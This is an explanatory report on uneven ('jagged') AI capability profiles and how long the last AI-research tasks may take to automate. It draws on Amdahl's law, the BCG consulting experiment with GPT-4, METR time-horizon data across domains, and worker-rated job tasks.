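# Uneven AI capability profiles and how long the last research tasks will take to automate

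## What does it mean to call an AI system's abilities jagged?

Jaggedness is the usual name for unevenness in an AI system's abilities. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, and users often cannot tell beforehand whether a model will succeed. The idea has become important in a dispute about the future of AI research. If AI systems come to do most of this research but keep failing at some of it, people will still have to do the rest. How long they must do so depends partly on how uneven the systems remain.

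GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a convenient example. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. That is the company's own figure, and OpenAI has a stake in the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that existed then. That access does not seem to have inflated the score of OpenAI's earlier model, though. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had held back.

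The same model does badly on questions about ordinary pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and video clips that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty human annotators got 93.1% right. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of 25 models. Its score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so the questions do depend on seeing them. The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only the 522 of 3,466 drafted questions on which three rounds of reviewers agreed. But the rules they list don't select for questions that models fail, so they do little to explain a gap of nearly forty points.

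An AI system's capability profile is a list of its scores across many tasks. The profile is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern, so that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether the system can do it. A weak spot is a task or skill on which the system falls below the human reference level while exceeding it on others. For example, intuitive questions about pictures are a weak spot of GPT-6 Astra.

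How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system, but it is still some guide. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right, roughly as one would expect if the same puzzles were hard for people and machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

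### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

Researchers noticed that AI abilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years, so people do them without conscious effort and easily overlook how complex they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people notice the effort it takes.

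Moravec was comparing different machines, each built for its own task. A language model's abilities are uneven within a single system, and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses has also changed. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, something computers had always been good at. So the rule that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard no longer covers every case, though it fits GPT-6 Astra's trouble with parked cars well enough.

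The word "jagged" goes back at least to a paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues posted in September 2023, which described a "jagged technological frontier". In their experiment, AI help improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it does badly, and it is called jagged because tasks that people find equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it.

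Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on 25 July 2024. His example was that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Within three minutes Mollick had pointed him to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might well have come across it. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the history of the expression for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange.

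"Jagged frontier" and "jagged intelligence" have slightly different uses. "Frontier" suits a worker deciding what to delegate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the phenomenon, uses this sense to describe how a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users cannot find out where it is reliable. "Jagged intelligence" describes the system's mix of abilities. Karpathy wrote that in the human brain, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood, as quoted in a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express. Mitchell (2026) similarly writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind of skill often predicts ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI.

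These failures are disorienting because people expect abilities to go together. Someone who can solve a research-level mathematics problem can almost certainly judge a parking space, and everyday trust in qualifications and exams depends on this kind of inference. A language model's high score on one task justifies much less confidence about its performance on another.

### Jagged compared with whom?

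Karpathy's definition depends on the phrase "by human standards", which he applied both to the things that work extremely well and to the things that fail catastrophically. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Nobody is equally good at everything, so they use a population of people as the reference instead of an individual. Even a population has peaks and dips; for example, most adults recognise a friend's face more reliably than they multiply four-digit numbers in their heads. A system with the same peaks and dips counts as smooth under this definition.

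Smoothness therefore doesn't depend on how capable a system is. A system that was worse than people by the same amount at every task would be smooth, and so would one that was better by the same amount at every task. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose, a single number for the spread of a model's scores relative to people, would be zero for both. Jaggedness doesn't always involve a weak spot, either. A model that was far better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at everything else would have a very uneven profile, but there would be nothing that people did better. Only weak spots leave work for people, but they are easy to confuse with jaggedness because current models have both.

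Whether a system appears to have a weak spot depends partly on the human baseline its scores are compared with. Morris and colleagues discuss two baselines, the average adult and the expert. A model may write better code than the average adult, who writes none, and still be weak at coding compared with professional programmers. The expert baseline is the natural one for research work.

Measuring jaggedness also requires choosing a list of tasks. Psychological theories of human cognition offer roughly ten to twenty broad abilities, which make for a readable chart but may hide a weakness within a category. Lists of occupational skills are much finer. A US Department of Labor database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's classification has about 14,000 skills. A finer list is more likely to reveal a weak spot in the model. Morris and colleagues also warn that a list drawn from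 human psychology may leave out skills that models have and people lack.

Morris and colleagues' basic comparison is between a bare model and people without aids, though in practice both use calculators and search engines. Models usually work inside a harness, the software that gives them tools, memory and repeated attempts. A task that the bare model does badly may no longer be a weak spot when the model works in its harness.

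### The last tasks

The automation threshold of a task is the level of capability at which people can hand the task to AI without doing part of it themselves. A single success does not show that a system has reached this threshold.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when the score required them to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, at 92.4%. These numbers probably overstate how often models make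 mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once. Still, the consistent score is the relevant one if nobody is going to check the answers.

Longer tasks can fall short of the threshold in less obvious ways. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that the jaggedness of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to do an original study in his field, entrepreneurship. The model chose a question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project and thought the result was close to a real contribution. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the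 model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and cut nothing. It had not registered its plan in advance, although he had asked it to, and no person had fully checked the results. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but in this case the model could produce the draft almost alone, while the study as a whole still needed a person.

The residual tail is the period in which AI does most tasks of a given kind but a few still need people. The term also refers to those remaining tasks.

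A few leftover tasks can matter a great deal, for a reason that computer engineers have known since the 1960s. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes up. Suppose a piece of work takes one unit of time, AI takes over a share *f* of it, and AI does that share *s* times faster. The work people still do takes 1 − *f*, and the automated part takes *f*/*s*. The speedup *S* of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

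S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Take a project that needs 100 working days, and an AI system that is 100 times faster than people at whatever it can do.

| Share automated | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | about 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | about 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | about 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Automating half of the work with a machine a hundred times faster than a person only doubles the pace. If the machine does 90% of the work, the 10% that people still do takes up more than nine-tenths of the total time, so even an infinitely fast machine would only raise the speedup from about 9 to 10. Increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies the speedup by more than five, and automating the last 1% then doubles it.

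In the formula, *f* is a share of the original working time, so one leftover task that takes up a fifth of that time limits the speedup as much as twenty leftover tasks that take up a hundredth each. The formula assumes that the human and automated parts happen one after the other, and that the human part takes as long as it did before. It gives the speedup at each level of automation, but not how long it takes to get from one level to the next.

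### The argument for a slow finish

That missing piece, the time between 90% and 99%, is what the argument from jaggedness tries to supply. Applied to AI research, it has four steps:

1. Capability profiles are uneven. AI systems exceed people on some tasks and have weak spots on others.
2. The unevenness persists as models improve. Each new generation has weak spots, even if they are not always the same ones.
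3. The weak spots include tasks that AI research needs, so people have to keep doing those tasks.
4. The weak spots close separately and slowly. Tasks reach their automation thresholds one after another, with long gaps between them.

The conclusion is that, for a long time, AI will do most of the work of AI research, but the pace will still depend on the people who do the rest.

Someone could accept the first two steps and reject the third if the lasting weak spots were in abilities that research doesn't need. Critics more often dispute the fourth step, arguing that the last weak spots could close in quick succession, or together if one general improvement fixed them all. The last research tasks would then not take long to automate, however jagged the profile had been. Later sections test each step against the evidence.

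## What did the consulting experiment find?

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name is evidence for the first step of that argument, that AI abilities are uneven. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released the results in a 2023 working paper, and Organization Science published the revised article, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026. Both describe the same experiment, run in spring 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The journal's figures for the quality of people's work are lower than the working paper's. They are probably more accurate, because more graders scored each answer and the article was peer reviewed.

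The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, to run two experiments. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. In one experiment, 385 of them developed a product for a fictional shoe company. In the other, 373 advised the head of a fictional clothing company.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. The first had no AI, the second could use GPT-4 through a company platform that logged every prompt and reply, and the third had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Participants also had incentives to try hard. Honest effort earned them a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, but the worst 5% lost it, and supervisors were told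 about the top 20%.

The researchers preregistered the experiment's design, outcomes and main analyses, but not the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. They had therefore committed in advance to comparing people with and without AI, but not to explaining the results by the frontier. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, which collected the data, and the working paper discloses that a fourth advised the firm on AI strategy.

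### Eighteen questions about a shoe

Consultants had 90 minutes to answer the shoe project's 18 questions. They thought up at least ten shoes for a neglected market, chose one, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, planned a focus group and outlined a 2,500-word article about the process. In practice, "inside the frontier" meant that the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to such questions from simple prompts.

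Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the questions and reached the last one about 25% sooner. Business students, who graded the answers without knowing which group wrote them, scored the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher on average. The gain was 29.9% for consultants who had only the tool and 33.9% for those who also had the overview. The often-repeated figure of 40% comes from the working paper, which reported gains of 38% and 42.5% based on two graders per answer instead of three.

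These percentages depend a lot on who does the grading. When the researchers used GPT-4 as an extra grader, the gain shrank to between 17% and 19%, mostly because GPT-4 gave the group without AI an average of 7.1 out of 10, while the business students gave it 4.4. The gain in points was similar for both graders, at roughly 1.2 to 1.5. Design students with footwear experience also graded all 18 answers and found a slightly larger gain than the business students did. But when design students rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%.

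Much of the improvement came from GPT-4's own text. For the working paper, the researchers compared each answer with the model's replies, character by character, on a scale where 1 means an exact copy. The most common average for a consultant was about 0.87, roughly the score from changing a few words. Those who kept more of the model's text got higher marks. Some may have refined their prompts until the reply was good, while others may have pasted the first reply, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. The shoe ideas of consultants with GPT-4 also resembled one another more than the ideas of those without it, a drawback that individual marks didn't reflect.

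### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

For the other experiment, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly without close guidance. They started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews and needed several attempts to get the task right. In the final version, the chief executive of a company called Kleding wants to know which of its three brands, for men, women or children, to invest in to increase revenue. The consultant gets a spreadsheet of financial results for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders, and has an hour to write 500 to 750 words that name one brand, defend the choice and suggest how to improve the brand.

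The spreadsheet looks complete, but details in the interviews change how to read it. A user who pasted in the instructions, the figures and the interviews would get the wrong recommendation. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), GPT-4 processed the surface numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interview notes. So it had all the information it needed, but it didn't use a few interview remarks to correct the conclusion the spreadsheet seemed to support.

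Without AI, 84.5% of consultants (109 of 129) named the right brand, compared with 70.6% (84 of 119) of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% (75 of 125) of those who also had the prompting overview. The overview did not help, and the group that received it did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level and may be due to chance. On average, the AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI, a relative fall of about 23%. The phrase "19% less likely" in the journal's abstract confuses percentage points with percent.

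| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average mark out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: mark for coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

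The figures of 70.6% and 60% combine the results of consultants who followed GPT-4 and those who did not. They are not GPT-4's own scores, since no group consisted of GPT-4 answering alone. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and the consultants who ignored its recommendation did as well as the group without AI, then about a sixth of the consultants given GPT-4 without the overview must have followed it, and nearly three in ten of those given both. The true shares may be larger, because a well-directed GPT-4 could probably reach the right answer some of the time. Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right.

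Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' memos more coherent and persuasive, even among memos that recommended the wrong brand. A manager could not have spotted the mistakes from the quality of the writing. The AI users also spent 18% less time on the case with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with the overview. Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that the AI users had fallen "asleep at the wheel", a phrase from an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua. In that experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool put in less effort and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer tool or none.

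Some of the contrast between the two experiments comes from how the researchers scored them. The case had a correct answer, but the shoe project did not, so graders judged its creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. GPT-4 also improved the subjective marks for the case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues defend using both measures on the grounds that consulting firms assess work this way, but they accept that subjective marks may be biased. Nobody checked whether the shoes would have sold, so a mistake in the shoe project as serious as choosing the wrong brand in the case could have gone unnoticed.

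### Who gained, and how they worked

GPT-4 helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones on the shoe project. The researchers split the consultants who had AI in half by their scores on the first task, which they did without AI. In the working paper, the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives 31% and 11% for the journal version.

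These percentages compare people with their own earlier marks, not with the group that had no AI. A reader commenting on One Useful Thing objected that the pattern looks like regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom half because they happened to do badly on the first task, and they will do better next time with or without help. The reader suggested splitting the group without AI in the same way to see whether its bottom half also improved. The journal's chart of the skill effect still covers only consultants who had AI. Regression to the mean can't explain everything, though, because it would pull the top half down, and the top half went up. GPT-4 probably helped both halves, but it is uncertain how much more it helped the weaker one.

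On the brand case, skill gave consultants only weak protection. Those who had got the first, unaided case right were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the main one right. Having GPT-4 lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 14 points, or 24 with the overview.

The working paper describes two styles among the consultants who used the model successfully. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and the model. For example, one consultant worked out the recommendation himself, then gave GPT-4 the facts and asked it to draft the memo. "Cyborgs" worked with the model on every part of the job. They gave it a role to play, asked it to check its own analysis, pointed out contradictions and argued with its answers.

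Working this closely with the model seems to have made cyborgs less accurate. According to Fortune (2026), even those who asked the model to check its work were sometimes convinced by its confident arguments for a wrong answer. AllMind's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, a secondhand digest, covers 244 consultants, the same number as had AI on the brand case. It classes 60% as cyborgs, 14% as centaurs and 27% as "self-automators", who worked fastest and engaged least. The centaurs were the most accurate, but there were only about 34 of them, and they had chosen their own way of working. Consultants who were already confident in their analysis may have been more inclined to do it themselves.

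### One case, one model, one date

The Kleding case shows that ordinary-looking consulting work in 2023 included at least one task on which GPT-4 made skilled people worse. It can't show how common such tasks were, because the researchers looked for one and stopped when they found it. Mollick wrote that finding it "wasn't easy", and according to the working paper, it was hard to design a task on which highly skilled people would consistently beat the model. This may mean that weak spots were already rare among tasks that take an hour and fit into a prompt. But the speedup in Amdahl's law is limited by how much time the leftover tasks take up, not by how common they are, and the experiment didn't estimate that time.

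The tasks also drew criticism. A strategy consultant commenting on Mollick's post was puzzled by the shoe questions, since consultants rarely write taglines, and thought the exercise felt like a simulation. The journal version addresses this concern with a survey of 11 senior BCG managers, who said the tasks resembled their consultants' daily work and tested skills that matter for hiring and promotion. These managers were well placed to judge, but their firm helped design the tasks.

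The experiment is stronger evidence that the boundary of GPT-4's abilities was hard to see. The participants were trained professionals doing familiar work, with money at stake, and they were free to ignore the tool. Many still followed it to the wrong brand. Calculations based on Amdahl's law miss this effect because they assume that people do their remaining share of the work as well as before. In the Kleding case, that share was to notice what the interviews implied. Most consultants did so without help, but fewer did once GPT-4 was doing the rest. If the same happens in research, people could do the last human tasks worse while AI speeds up everything around them, though one case is weak evidence for that.

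An experiment with a single model cannot show how long a weak spot lasts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. Their journal version added new graders but no newer model, and a brief search found no rerun of the Kleding case with a model from 2025 or 2026. Outsiders would struggle to rerun it from the working paper, which includes the assignment but not the spreadsheet or the interviews. If a current model succeeded, that would show only that this weak spot had closed. The researchers would then have to search for another task that consultants do well and the new model does badly, and the length of that search would be better evidence about the frontier than the old case.

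The closest recent evidence is *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which tested models on BusinessCaseBench, a set of open-ended business cases. Frontier models scored highly on its standard measure but did much worse on a stricter one that requires a complete answer. Claude Fable 5, much larger than the public models before it, scored almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The paper tentatively concludes that optimising a model for software engineering does not necessarily improve its business analysis. No people used the models in this test, so it can't show whether a consultant today would be quicker to notice a wrong recommendation.

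## How much do time horizons differ between domains?

One consulting case can show that a weak spot exists, but comparing coding with driving or mathematics requires a common scale. The most widely used scale is how long tasks take skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures these times and works out the task length beyond which a model is more likely to fail than succeed. That length is the model's time horizon.

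### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Others, such as rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster, take a working day.

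Professionals with about five years' experience were then timed doing most of the tasks, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. METR ignores those failures because many had causes that don't apply to models, such as a lack of relevant expertise.

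Next, the model attempts each task about eight times, in a harness that lets it run code. An automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers plot success against the logarithm of task length and fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%.

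A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Several researchers have tried to explain why models succeed at some tasks and fail at others that take people about as long.

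Time horizons also depend on which people METR times. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and models failed in all 30 attempts. METR's published horizons use the times of people new to the project. The horizons would be several times shorter if METR timed insiders instead, and the researchers whose work AI companies hope to automate are insiders.

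### Current figures and the ceiling

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for its Time Horizon 1.1 release and remeasured 14 models. The 50% horizon grew from a few minutes to more than five hours in under three years.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
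| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or about every 89 days counting only models released since 2024. In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake, and the fix lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

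The confidence intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. When METR reviewed its own statistics (METR, 2026), it found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. The LessWrong forum post *How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even by accident.

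METR's trend is more reliable than any single measurement, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon together and barely change the growth rate. But the suite can no longer measure the strongest models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It gives that model's 50% horizon only as a lower bound of 16 hours. METR had added no newer model by early September.

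### Gaps in level and gaps in pace

These horizons cover software and research tasks. To test whether other work follows the same trend, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people. Some estimates were rough. For competitive programming, Thomas Kwa used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews. Where a benchmark had published only an overall score, METR assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as in its own suite.

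| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (Mock AIME about 3) |
| Science questions | GPQA | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software |
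| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | no figure in the written results | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | none |

Computer use differs from software mainly in level. Its tasks involve operating websites and desktop programs, and in March 2025 the best horizon for them was about 50 times shorter than in software, or roughly two minutes. The doubling time was similar, though, so the gap amounts to a delay:

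delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months each. This matches METR's own estimate. If both domains sped up to a doubling every 89 days, the delay would shrink to about 16 months. If the computer-use horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026.

Self-driving has improved more slowly than software. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and the distance between interventions doubled every 20 months. If the software horizon doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in that time while the driving horizon doubles, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. In a residual tail, a domain that is behind but improving at the same pace adds a fixed wait, while a domain that improves more slowly adds a wait that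 grows with the horizon required. The driving data come from surveys and tracking apps for one company's product, and METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable numbers, is probably far ahead.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks on which they expect progress soon. Computer use was also the only domain with a very short horizon, and METR said it did not know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. It added that the date when AI research is automated probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated, which these benchmarks cover least.

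METR's written results also leave out robotics, even though the study collected data from a robotics benchmark. In a METR piece on the limits of the method, Kwa (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

AI time horizons are growing at a similar pace in cybersecurity and software. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the 4.7-month figure is based on 80% horizons,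 with each model limited to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models process. The lengths of these horizons are therefore not directly comparable with METR's 50% figures.

### The spread within one suite

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons measures how unevenly a model performs within a single suite. Setting the chance of success in METR's formula to 80% gives:

(t/h)^k = 1/4, so t = h / 4^(1/k)

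The 50% horizon is therefore 4^(1/k) times the 80% horizon. If task length predicted success perfectly, the model would succeed at every task up to some length and fail at every longer one. The success curve would drop vertically at that length, *k* would be infinite, and the two horizons would be equal.

The two horizons are far apart in practice. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on the older suite, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is about 11, which makes *k* a little under 0.6. So a model that completes about half of five-hour tasks still fails about one in five 27-minute tasks.

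People need much more than 80% reliability before they can stop checking the work. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The curve for Opus 4.5, taken literally, would put its 99% time horizon at about seven seconds, but METR doesn't report such figures. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

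METR's review gives several reasons to doubt that models are becoming more uneven, even though the ratio of 11 is higher than the 4 to 6 that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. The statistical mistake METR fixed in March 2026 had made every curve too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is still around ten after the fix, but much of it comes from a few failures on easy tasks. Simply counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon to more than 2 hours, for a ratio of about 4.

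Improving the model's results on easy tasks lowered its 50% horizon because the formula has only two adjustable numbers. A failure on a short task flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR also tried giving every model's curve the same steepness, and this version best predicted results on unseen tasks, so the differences in steepness between models may be mostly noise. Claude Mythos Preview's results aren't evidence either way, because its 50% horizon is known only as a lower bound, so the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons isn't usable.

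Errors in the human timings flatten the curve too. If a task really takes four hours but the one person METR timed finished in one, a model that fails it is counted as failing a one-hour task. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. A very rough correction for this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, reducing a ratio of ten between the two to about six. METR says the true reduction in the 50% horizon could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Even at a ratio of six, a model that does half of all six-hour tasks would fail one in five one-hour tasks.

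### Job tasks rated by workers

On some benchmarks, task length hardly predicts success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's pay, which should roughly reflect the hours involved.

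*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak relationship across a much broader range of work. Their group, MIT FutureTech, took job tasks from the US Department of Labor's database and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned the tasks into specific, self-contained assignments of about 150 words. The 41 models tested, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words.

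The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each estimated how long the assignment would take a person and scored answers from five models on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The July 2026 revision of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The April version had about half as many tasks and 17,000 ratings, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

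Raters judged 60% of the answers usable as they were, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. Success depended only slightly on task length. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about a quarter lower for a task ten times longer, which lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. In METR's formula, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.12.

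| Tasks and models | *k* | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | If success is 60% now, success on tasks ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, models up to early 2025 | about 0.9 | about 5 | about 17% |
| METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.6 | about 11 | about 28% |
| MIT job tasks, all 41 models | about 0.12 | more than 100,000 | about 53% |

A ratio of more than 100,000 means that the horizon is not a useful measure of these tasks. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The figure is about 1.08 in the MIT data, so METR's rule leads to the same conclusion.

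Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%, but the rate didn't fall significantly as tasks got longer, so a time horizon for legal work would mean very little. Business and financial tasks had a success rate of 55.6%, which declined slightly with task length. The text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate, 69.0%. The 19-point gap between the best and worst families is much narrower than the gaps between METR's domains, partly because the researchers had already removed tasks that language models couldn't help with.

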